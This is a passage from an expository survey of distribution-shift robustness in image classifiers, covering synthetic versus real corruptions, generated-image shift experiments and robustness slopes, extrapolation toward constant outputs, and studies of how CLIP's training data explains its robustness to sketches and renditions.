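| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
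| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | |

Everything that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur. Across the ten networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between the two error rates is about 0.94. But the gains were much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix, for example, lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur. ImageNet-C's blurs therefore seem good for predicting how networks will rank on real blur, but poor for estimating the size of the differences between them.

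The combination's clean error on ImageNet was 24.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 23.9%, so general accuracy can't explain this gain. Taori and colleagues' main objection to earlier robustness claims therefore doesn't apply to it.

But augmentation hardly helped when the photographs came from a different country. The ordinary network's error on shopfronts rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France, and the best alternative lowered the error in France by only 1.3 points. On DeepFashion Remixed, no method improved accuracy on shifted pictures much beyond what its accuracy on ordinary pictures would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that no method helped consistently and recommend testing on several kinds of shift.

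The two groups disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but they put more weight on the networks trained with extra data, which reached as much as 29.1 points. That comparison is not entirely fair, because some of those networks had trained on Instagram images, which include many artistic renditions, while ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude such renditions.

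Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups could be right, because gains on a synthetic corruption should carry over only to real images that look similar. They had found the same pattern between training edits and synthetic corruptions, using their minimal sample distance. The proposal fits the results quite well. Synthetic blur resembles real blur, and edits that distort texture have something in common with paintings and cartoons, but blur and noise don't reproduce the differences between American and French shopfronts. However, Mintun and colleagues did not test their proposal on real images. A proper test would have to measure how similar two shifts are before checking whether a gain carries over, since it would otherwise be easy to call them similar just because it did.

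### Real fog and real cameras

Synthetic fog can differ from real fog. In uniform real fog, the fraction of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance $d$ is $e^{-kd}$, where $k$ depends on the fog's density. With $k=0.02$ per metre, 82% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 14% from a car 100 metres away. Synthetic benchmarks such as ImageNet-C instead set the fog's strength with fixed parameters for all images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes this as putting controlled variation ahead of physical realism, and contrasts these benchmarks with datasets such as Foggy Cityscapes, which model how fog depends on distance and light. A network could learn to handle an even haze and still miss a distant car in real fog.

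Researchers can produce the real damage from bad light and wrong camera settings in a laboratory. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of a screen showing ImageNet pictures, taken with the room's lamps on or off. A screen gives off its own light, so the room's lighting matters less than it would for an ordinary object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) followed with ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs of objects that give off no light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on vision-language models that covers both datasets, describes these objects as printed pictures photographed under six kinds of lighting.

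For each scene and lighting condition, the camera takes five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed settings. The fixed settings combine three shutter speeds, three lens openings and three levels of ISO, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the light it receives. Shutter speed changes the brightness by a factor of up to 250, ISO by up to 64, and the lens opening by about 10, so the brightest setting makes a scene about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Some photographs are therefore bound to be almost entirely black or white. As with the strongest noise in ImageNet-C, we learn little about the network from its errors on such photographs.

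The less extreme settings in ImageNet-ES Diverse test real camera damage better than photographs collected from the web do. Blurry photographs on Flickr show different objects from sharp ones, and some may be harder to classify for reasons other than blur. In ImageNet-ES Diverse, the same print appears under every setting, so a difference in accuracy must come from the light or the camera. The prints are flat, though, so the dataset can't reproduce the way fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

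The 2025 work also takes a different approach to robustness, with a method called Lens that adjusts the camera's settings to each scene to get a better picture. This could help with a dark room or a badly chosen shutter speed, but no camera setting will make a French shopfront look more like the North American images a network was trained on.

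## Generated images at a controlled distance from the training data

We can't easily tell whether French shopfronts differ more from North American ones than blurry photographs do from sharp ones, so it is hard to compare the accuracy networks lose with each change. Friedman and Chowers avoided this problem by using an image generator to make both the training and test images, which let them choose how different the two sets were.

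### How the generator sets the shift

The generator is a trained network that turns a list of random numbers and a label the user chooses, such as "dog", into a picture. The same list and label always give the same picture, and a small change to the list changes the picture slightly. For pictures like those in CIFAR-10, the list has 3,072 numbers, as many as the picture has colour values, so every list is a point in a 3,072-dimensional *latent space*. Friedman and Chowers took the training pictures from one region of this space and the test pictures from another.

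Write $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{test}}$ for the sets of pictures that the two regions can produce, and $|S|$ for the size of a set. The *shift intensity* is

$$\mathcal{I}=1-\frac{|S_{\text{train}}\cap S_{\text{test}}|}{|S_{\text{test}}|},$$

the share of the test region that the training region does not cover. If the training region covers 70% of the test region, the intensity is 0.3. The definition ignores how often each picture occurs, so it suits sources that spread their pictures fairly evenly.

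There are three kinds of shift. In the *extend* shift, the training pictures come from half the surface of a sphere in latent space, and the test pictures come from that half plus a strip beyond its edge. In the *overlap* shift, the test pictures come from another half of the sphere, rotated from the first by some angle. In the *truncation* shift, the latent vectors for the training pictures are drawn from a narrow bell curve, and those for the test pictures are drawn from wider ones.

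In the overlap shift, two halves of a sphere whose centres are $\theta$ degrees apart share a fraction $1-\theta/180$ of their area, so the intensity is $\theta/180$. A rotation of 45° gives an intensity of 0.25, and one of 90° gives 0.5.

The published recipe does not quite match this description. To make a training picture for the extend shift, the program picks a random point on the sphere and moves it halfway towards a fixed target. The points all then lie in the half of the sphere around the target, but they don't fill it. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all random points start about 90° from the target, so nearly all end up 45° from it, give or take 1°. For a test set extended by 20°, the program moves the points less, so they end up about 55° away. The angle still controls the strength of the shift, but hardly any test points lie among the training points, even though the nominal test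 region contains the whole training region.

Friedman and Chowers could not calculate the intensity from a finite set of pictures, so they measured the shift by the average nearest-neighbour distance from the test pictures to the training pictures.

### The straight line and its slope

Each generated dataset had 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, the same as CIFAR-10. Friedman and Chowers also made versions with ten ImageNet classes, in pictures 64 pixels wide. The shifted pictures looked much like the training pictures to people, but every classifier trained only on the original region lost accuracy on them, and the truncation shift lowered it the most.

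On the CIFAR-10 versions, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the nearest-neighbour distance grew. We can write this as

$$\text{acc}(d)\approx\text{acc}(d_0)+s\,(d-d_0),$$

where $d$ is the distance of the shifted test set and $d_0$ is the distance of an unshifted one. The distance $d_0$ is above zero because new pictures from the training region are not copies of the old ones. The number $s$ is the *robustness slope*, in percentage points of accuracy per unit of distance. A slope of 0 means that the shift does no harm, and a steeply negative one means that accuracy falls quickly.

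Suppose network A has 94% accuracy without a shift and a slope of −5, and network B has 90% and a slope of −3:

| Extra distance $d-d_0$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 90% |
| 1 | 89% | 87% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 74% | 78% |

Network B is more robust by this score, but it is the better choice only if the test pictures are more than 2 units further away than usual. If another way of measuring doubled every distance, the slopes would halve to −2.5 and −1.5 with no change in either network, so slopes are comparable only when researchers measure distance in the same way.

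This line relates accuracy to the distance of the test set, unlike the one that Miller and colleagues found, which relates the accuracies of many models on the same two tests. It can't continue indefinitely, because guessing among ten equally common labels is right 10% of the time, and network A would reach that level at an extra distance of 16.8.

The experiment does not establish that distance itself causes the loss. Increasing the shift changes many properties of the pictures, and any property that changed steadily would also produce a line. Friedman and Chowers found the result surprising because pixel values can differ greatly between two pictures of similar objects, and that difference should not affect a robust classifier.

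### What changes the slope

Training with RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes to images, raised every tested model's accuracy on unshifted images and made accuracy fall more slowly as the shift grew. Accuracy still dropped by around 10% under the shifts. Friedman and Chowers suggest that the edits add images from outside the original training region, which makes the effective shift smaller. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training edits help most when some of them resemble the test corruption.

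Doubling the number of training pictures made almost no difference to ResNet20, a small convolutional network, when the extra pictures came from the same region. When the training pictures came from the whole latent space, which includes the test region, the same network lost no accuracy. This rules out the possibility that the other losses arose because the shifted pictures were harder to recognise or wrongly labelled, since this network should then have lost accuracy too.

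Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity. Larger collections of real photographs tend to include more kinds of scene, which may be why Taori and colleagues found that extra data sometimes helped. The results from generated images are consistent with that finding.

ResNet20, a convolutional network, was more robust to the overlap shift than a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer or a support vector machine. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it can recognize a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. The other designs have to learn more of this from examples, and 50,000 tiny pictures are not many to learn it from.

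### Larger images and pre-trained networks

All these networks started from random values and trained on small pictures, so the ranking may not hold for the networks people normally use. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a test on larger images, by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce about 192,000 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a small add-on to the generator for each combination of class and shift, and its strength setting controls, for example, how much snow appears. The 14 shifts include rain, fog, cartoons and tattoos.

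A strong setting can make the generator stop drawing the requested object, and even a perfect classifier would then be marked wrong. Dünkel and colleagues used four automatic checks to remove such pictures. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining pictures did not show the right object.

The table gives the relative corruption error, the measure that compares a network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's. The networks have similar numbers of parameters and learned from the same data:

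| Network | Type | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 92.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional, newer design | 68.6% |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, newer training method | 61.0% |
| VMamba | State-space model | 57.4% |

The ordinary transformer was again less robust than the convolutional networks, but DeiT3, a transformer of the same size with better training, was more robust than both. Pre-training on a larger labelled collection reduced the ordinary transformer's error from 92.6% to 72.2%, and pre-training on ImageNet without labels reduced it to 63.6%. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reports that pre-training and augmentation make networks considerably more robust. The advantage of convolution that Friedman and Chowers found is therefore probably due more to training from scratch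 on little data than to a general weakness of transformers.

Accuracy did not always fall steadily in this benchmark. Networks failed on more and more pictures as snow increased, but with the cartoon style many failures came suddenly at a strength of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have started to predict "comic book", one of ImageNet's labels. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, a ResNet-50 stayed near 95% accuracy under weather changes up to a strength of 1.5 and began to lose accuracy at 2.0.

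These results don't refute the straight line, because strength is a generator setting, not a distance. Accuracy could be flat at first because weak settings barely move the images away from the training data. But the results do mean that one slope may describe a network badly across different kinds of shift. For the painting style, even the ranking of networks changed with strength. The ordinary transformer did best at a low strength and worse than other networks at a high one.

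### Which distance predicts the loss

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared several distances on real photographs. Its models predict how strongly neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to a photograph. Electrodes recorded the responses of seven macaques to 8,233 different photographs over 109 sessions. A pre-trained network turned each photograph into features, and a linear model learned to predict the responses from those features.

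To create shifts, Madan and colleagues sorted each session's photographs by a property such as contrast or colour saturation, then held out a quarter or a fifth of them for testing, taken from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking. Predictions were much worse on the held-out photographs. When the highest values were held out, the score was between 20% and 66% of its level on an ordinary test set, depending on the network and the property.

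They then compared three measures of the shift. The first, *closest cosine distance*, is a nearest-neighbour distance based on the angle between two feature lists. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two datasets' means. For the third, they trained a classifier to tell the training photographs from the test ones, which is easier when the two sets differ more.

The closest cosine distance predicted performance best. Its rank correlation with performance was −0.45 across all the splits based on contrast, colour and similar properties. The correlation was −0.49 on test sets that Madan and colleagues had built by sorting photographs by cosine distance, but that comparison favours the cosine measure. Mintun and colleagues had also found that a corruption's distance to the closest training edit predicted errors better than its distance to the average edit.

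A correlation of −0.45 leaves much of the variation in performance to other causes, though, probably including differences between monkeys and sessions. Madan and colleagues also report that the relative order of the models changed drastically from one shift to another. The photographs were fairly ordinary, so they may have resembled the data used to pre-train the networks. In that case, the shift mainly tested the linear model on top.

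The features used to compute a distance can matter as much as the formula. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tried to pick out a classifier's reliable answers by checking how close each test image was to the ImageNet training images. They scored the method on a scale where 0 is no better than keeping every answer and 1 is ideal. For the same transformer and the same held-out ImageNetV2 photographs, the score was 0.45 with features from DINOv2 and 0.19 with features from the much smaller MobileNet.

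The same is true outside vision. *CaliPPer* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that predict whether immune receptors bind to particular targets. A distance measured on three parts of the receptor and target together correlated with performance in every model, with a strength of 0.80 to 0.92. For the five T-cell models, the average strength was 0.87 with this combined distance and 0.43 with a simple count of the edits between sequences, which used only one of the three parts.

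In Zheng and colleagues' study, performance fell roughly exponentially, steeply at first and then more slowly. Over a short range, an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line. For example, an exponential curve that falls from 90% to 80% passes through 84.9% at the midpoint, while a straight line passes through 85%. The straight line found with the generated images could therefore be part of a longer exponential curve.

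*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a measure of similarity based on the classifier itself. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the network's parameters would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. A network trained on handwritten digits was more accurate on printed digits that were similar to its training data by this measure. The measure may be more relevant to the network's errors than pixel distance, but it gives different distances for every network, which makes their slopes harder to compare.

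### What a network outputs far from its data

A falling accuracy doesn't tell us what the network answers instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that its outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is usually close to the best answer for someone who can't see the input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i),$$

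where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Kang and colleagues call $f^*$ the *optimal constant solution*. For a classifier trained on ten equally common labels, it is a probability of 10% for each label. For a network that estimates age with a squared-error loss, it is the average age in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, as Madan and colleagues later did. In general, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to give less confident outputs for inputs they misclassify, so this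 choice probably exaggerated the drift toward the constant solution on that dataset.

In this explanation, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Suppose a layer passes on the first of two features and ignores the second. If a training picture has features (5, 1), the layer passes on 5. An unfamiliar picture with features (1, 5) is just as far from zero, but the layer passes on only 1. After several layers, little of the unfamiliar picture's signal remains, so the output comes mostly from the *biases*, constants that the layers add regardless of the input.

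Kang and colleagues measured each step in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On rotated or noisy images, a smaller part of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to, and the signal shrank in the later layers. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved that the signal can shrink this way in simplified networks. Their theory predicts the right constant only if the training examples nearest the decision border have about the same mix of labels as the full training set.

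This drift could explain why, in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-152 labeled almost every image a bottle under strong noise. If every label has nearly the same probability, the network always picks the one with a slightly larger constant. The drift also explains why the line relating accuracy to distance must eventually level off, since a network that always gives the same label is right only as often as that label occurs.

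Developers can use the drift by changing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues gave a program 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. For a network trained to predict these rewards on CIFAR-10, the optimal constant is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ for each label and 0 for declining. As the images grew noisier, the network's predictions moved towards these values, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier can drift just as far, but it cannot decline, and it earned much less reward on strongly shifted data.

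Sometimes the outputs move further from the constant instead. An attack on an MNIST classifier had this effect, probably because it aligned the features with the weights. Impulse noise did the same to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, although blur caused the usual drift. The network gave the noisy faces higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A corruption can therefore produce confident errors if it resembles something the network has learned to detect.

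Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some training sets, the expected output of an infinitely wide network grows without limit as inputs move away from the data. Adding a single layer normalisation step, which rescales the features of each input to a standard range, prevents this. In small experiments where the input was a single number, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. The theorem only limits the size of the output, so the level need not be the optimal constant.

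*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that each result is correct for different kinds of network and input. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit because they must add up to 1, and many image networks contain normalisation layers. The paper considers the drift to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible answer than an absurd one. This is clearest in networks that output a single number. If a program estimates that someone is 900 years old, the user will notice the error, but an estimate of 35 could be either a good guess or the average of the training data.

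## CLIP retrained without the images closest to its tests

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million web images with their captions. It has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This objective is a *contrastive loss*. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for every label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is *zero-shot* classification, because CLIP needs no training on the labels themselves.

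One version of CLIP labels 63.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. But on the paintings, toys and cartoons of ImageNet-R, CLIP scores 69.2% and ResNet-50 only 36.1%. CLIP may be able to recognise a dog in a style it never trained on, or it may have trained on plenty of cartoon dogs from the web.

### Training data or training method

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions in training, the captions at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, which affects accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy on a shifted test beyond what accuracy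 on the standard test predicts).

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the ordinary labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

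They also ran the reverse experiment, with varied images and almost no language. They first trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it as a plain classifier on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet label. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with all their captions. Changing the test captions or the contrastive loss also made little difference to effective robustness.

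Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They have strong evidence that the captions are not the main cause, but "training distribution" covers everything about the images. CLIP could be robust because it learned better features from varied images, or just because some of its training images look like the test images.

### Similarity as a predictor

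Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, set out to separate these two explanations. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so the team used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that other researchers had used to train their own CLIP models. Their main test was ImageNet-Sketch, about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of objects from ImageNet's thousand classes.

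They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. The embeddings came from an already trained CLIP network. A test image's similarity to a whole training set $D$ is that of its nearest neighbour:

$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\ s(t,x).$$

CLIP's accuracy rose steadily with this number. It correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close match in LAION-400M (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate there.

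The correlation suggests that CLIP depends on images it has already trained on, but doesn't prove it. A sketch with a near-duplicate on the web is probably a clear drawing of a popular subject. It would be easier to classify even without the duplicate, and the training set probably has many other pictures of the same subject. Near-duplicates are also too rare to affect overall accuracy much. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found them for 3.1% of the sketches. If removing them cut CLIP's accuracy on those sketches from 69% to 35%, its overall accuracy would fall by about 1 point.

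A close neighbour may not be a copy either. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found that 19.8% of the images in one medical benchmark had a very close neighbour in a common training collection, but nearly all the matched pairs it inspected showed different patients, scanned in the same way from the same angle. With embeddings from a different network, the share was 4.2%.

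Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP after deleting 50, 100 or 150 million images from a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION images. Deleting the images most similar to the sketches lowered accuracy on the sketches much faster than deleting images at random. Deleting the least similar images barely reduced it until fewer than 100 million were left.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training set. But deleting 50 million images removed a large share of all pictures of ImageNet's objects, in any style, and accuracy usually fell on other ImageNet-based tests too.

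### Removing only the closest images

The main experiment removes far fewer images. ImageNet's training set consists almost entirely of photographs, so most sketches have no very close neighbour in it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet as a yardstick and deleted a web image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)>s(t,\text{ImageNet}).$$

Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.55 to it, and three web images have similarities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The rule deletes the first two. After this is done for every sketch, no remaining web image is closer to a sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph is. The researchers also added ImageNet's photographs to the web images, so each sketch's nearest-neighbour similarity became exactly what it was for ImageNet.

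They then trained CLIP from scratch on each reduced set. These are accuracies in percent:

| Web images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 59.7 |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
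| Those close to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 58.6 |

CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same 68.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's lead over such a network shrank from about 36 points to about 31, so the closest images account for roughly 15% of the original lead.

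The drop of 5.4 points seems too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in this experiment mean little. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 44.0% to 45.3% after the researchers removed images close to a different test. That removal should not have helped, so two training runs can probably differ by a point or so.

The result also shows that nearest-neighbour distance alone cannot reliably predict accuracy. With Friedman and Chowers' generated images, a network's accuracy fell almost linearly as this distance grew. Here, two training sets at the same distance from the sketches lead to accuracies of about 14% and 45%. The measure depends only on the closest training image, so it is the same whether a test sketch has one moderately similar neighbour or ten thousand.

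Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. They also pointed out a gap in their argument, which is that the network still trained on sketches. The rule removes sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog, but it leaves sketches of cats, horses and chairs in the training set.

### Removing whole styles

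The follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), closed this gap by removing every image in certain styles. One of the researchers sorted 19,000 random LAION images into photographs, *renditions* (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases. The main criterion was texture. Pictures with fine surface detail usually counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions.

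They trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on the 200 million LAION images. Stray sketches among the photographs would spoil the experiment, so they kept only images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence, using a threshold at which 98% of such decisions were correct on labelled examples. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They discarded the rest, nearly two thirds of the collection, as ambiguous. They cleaned the test sets the same way, since even ImageNet-R contains some ordinary photographs.

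The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models on the cleaned tests, in percent. Each model trained on 57 million images:

| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored all of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than 1 point. The loss relative to CLIP trained on random LAION images was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would eliminate it.

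The two sets of images probably differ in more than style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects the images contained, and some objects may be more common in drawings than in photographs. But the photograph-only model did slightly better than the random one on photographs, so a general shortage of useful training images can't be the explanation.

The follow-up's description of CLIP's generalisation to new styles as an illusion created by web-scale data is too strong for CLIP's robustness in general. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on everything, so CLIP's advantage there does not depend on artworks. It could still depend on web photographs that share the odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms of those tests, but nobody has removed all such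 photographs, and it would be hard to decide which to remove. The researchers had raised this problem in 2023, noting that people can more or less agree on what a sketch is, but that ImageNet-A's photographs have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

Training on photographs also improves accuracy on renditions somewhat. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

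### How both results can be true

CLIP lost 5 points of accuracy on sketches when it was retrained without the closest images, and more than half of its accuracy on them when it was retrained without any clear renditions. The follow-up explains the difference by running its classifiers on the training set from 2023. Removing everything close to any of the six tests had deleted only about a quarter of the images that the classifiers confidently identify as renditions, and at least 11 million renditions remained.

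The measurements are consistent, because CLIP doesn't need the particular drawings that most resemble the test but does need other drawings in its training data. The 2023 conclusion that CLIP's data make it generalise better needs qualifying, because much of the helpful diversity consisted of images in the same style as the test.

But CLIP may still have generalised from those 11 million renditions. If it learned what dogs look like from photographs, learned how drawings differ from photographs by training on drawings of cats, and then recognised a drawn dog, it generalised to a new combination of style and object. Researchers call this *compositional generalisation*. Recognising a drawing without having trained on any drawings is *domain generalisation*, which is usually considered harder.

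### New styles and new pairings

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models to tell these two abilities apart. They combined captioned photographs with DomainNet, a collection that shows 345 kinds of object as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles, which are very crude line drawings. For each style, they set some of the objects aside for testing. The table gives accuracy on sketches of the objects set aside, in percent:

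| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of DomainNet's other objects | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of DomainNet's other objects | 28.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| The four other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3 |

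Training on other styles helped a lot. A model trained on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, but no DomainNet sketches, classified 30.1% of the sketches correctly, compared with 19.5% for one trained on photographs. This is domain generalisation, though sketches have much in common with the other four styles.

Oddly, adding sketches of DomainNet's other objects lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. A model trained on sketches of cats and chairs but never of dogs can learn that sketches only show the objects it saw sketched in training. It will then tend to label a sketched dog as a cat. To test this, they trained with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This closed 70% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the model trained on sketches of the tested objects.

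The 36.9% may somewhat overstate performance, because this design only removes the objects that the shortcut favours from the list of answers. A model can still learn the shortcut, and users would often want it to choose between objects it has seen as sketches and objects it hasn't.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy in the 2023 experiment, when sketches of many other things remained in its training data. This fits their numbers well, but the 2023 rule removed a sketch only if it was closer to a test image than ImageNet's nearest image was. Some less similar dog sketches may have stayed in the training data, in which case the combination of dog and sketch was not entirely new to CLIP.

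The model clearly failed to generalise to doodles. After training on all the styles, it classified 50.7% of doodles correctly if it had trained on doodles of those objects, and 1.7% if it had not. Removing the word "quickdraw" from the training captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on objects it had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues argue that a network must share features and computations between styles to generalise. They found that the network's middle layers processed doodles less like the other styles, though the difference in computations was modest, with a similarity of 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

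An easier way of adding variety also helps little with doodles. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs per DomainNet class and used an image generator to produce extra training pictures in the other styles. Accuracy rose considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches but little on doodles, probably because the generator can't draw anything so crude. The classifier never trained on real sketches, but the generator very likely did, so this method brings in the missing style from the generator's training data.

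Kempf and colleagues also found some evidence against the finding that captions don't matter. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of styles became more robust with more variety, as CLIP did, but were consistently less robust than CLIP. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's richer captions. Training data still seem to matter most, but the training method may also help when the data are varied.

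### Why variety helps more than quantity

Feature space offers a simple picture of how a network could recognise a new pairing. Suppose that the features of an image are the sum of one part for its object and one for its style. Then

$$u_{\text{sketch, dog}}=u_{\text{photo, dog}}+u_{\text{sketch, cat}}-u_{\text{photo, cat}}.$$

In an invented example, a photographed dog has features (4, 0), a photographed cat has (1, 0) and a sketched cat has (1, 3). A sketched dog must then have (4, 3), so a classifier that identifies the object from the first number will get it right without any dog sketches in training.

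Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied when networks learn such features. They trained networks on simple images with two properties to recognise, such as colour and shape, and left out some combinations. With three values per property, giving a network four times as many images of the same combinations hardly helped. It was almost perfect on those combinations, but its accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on the left-out ones. Accuracy on the left-out combinations rose with more values per property and more combinations in training, passing 90% on most datasets once training covered more than three quarters of all combinations. The features also came close to adding up in the way described above.

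They proved that if features add up exactly and the parts are independent, training on two combinations per value is enough to get all the others right. Real networks need far more because they don't start with such features, though CLIP and DINOv2 partly have them. On each dataset, the best pre-trained model recognised at least one property in new combinations with over 90% accuracy, but none was reliable on all of them.

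This agrees with Friedman and Chowers' results with generated images and suggests why web data work so well. A web collection shows many of the same objects in sketches, photographs and cartoons, so a network can learn what the styles have in common.

Quantity does matter for rare objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on photographs with combinations of objects that had never occurred together in the training data, such as, say, a giraffe and a piano. The models had to find the right photograph for a caption. They did about as well as on familiar combinations, and the researchers could predict their success from the geometric mean of how often each object occurred in training:

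$$f_{\text{avg}}=\big(f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_n\big)^{1/n}.$$

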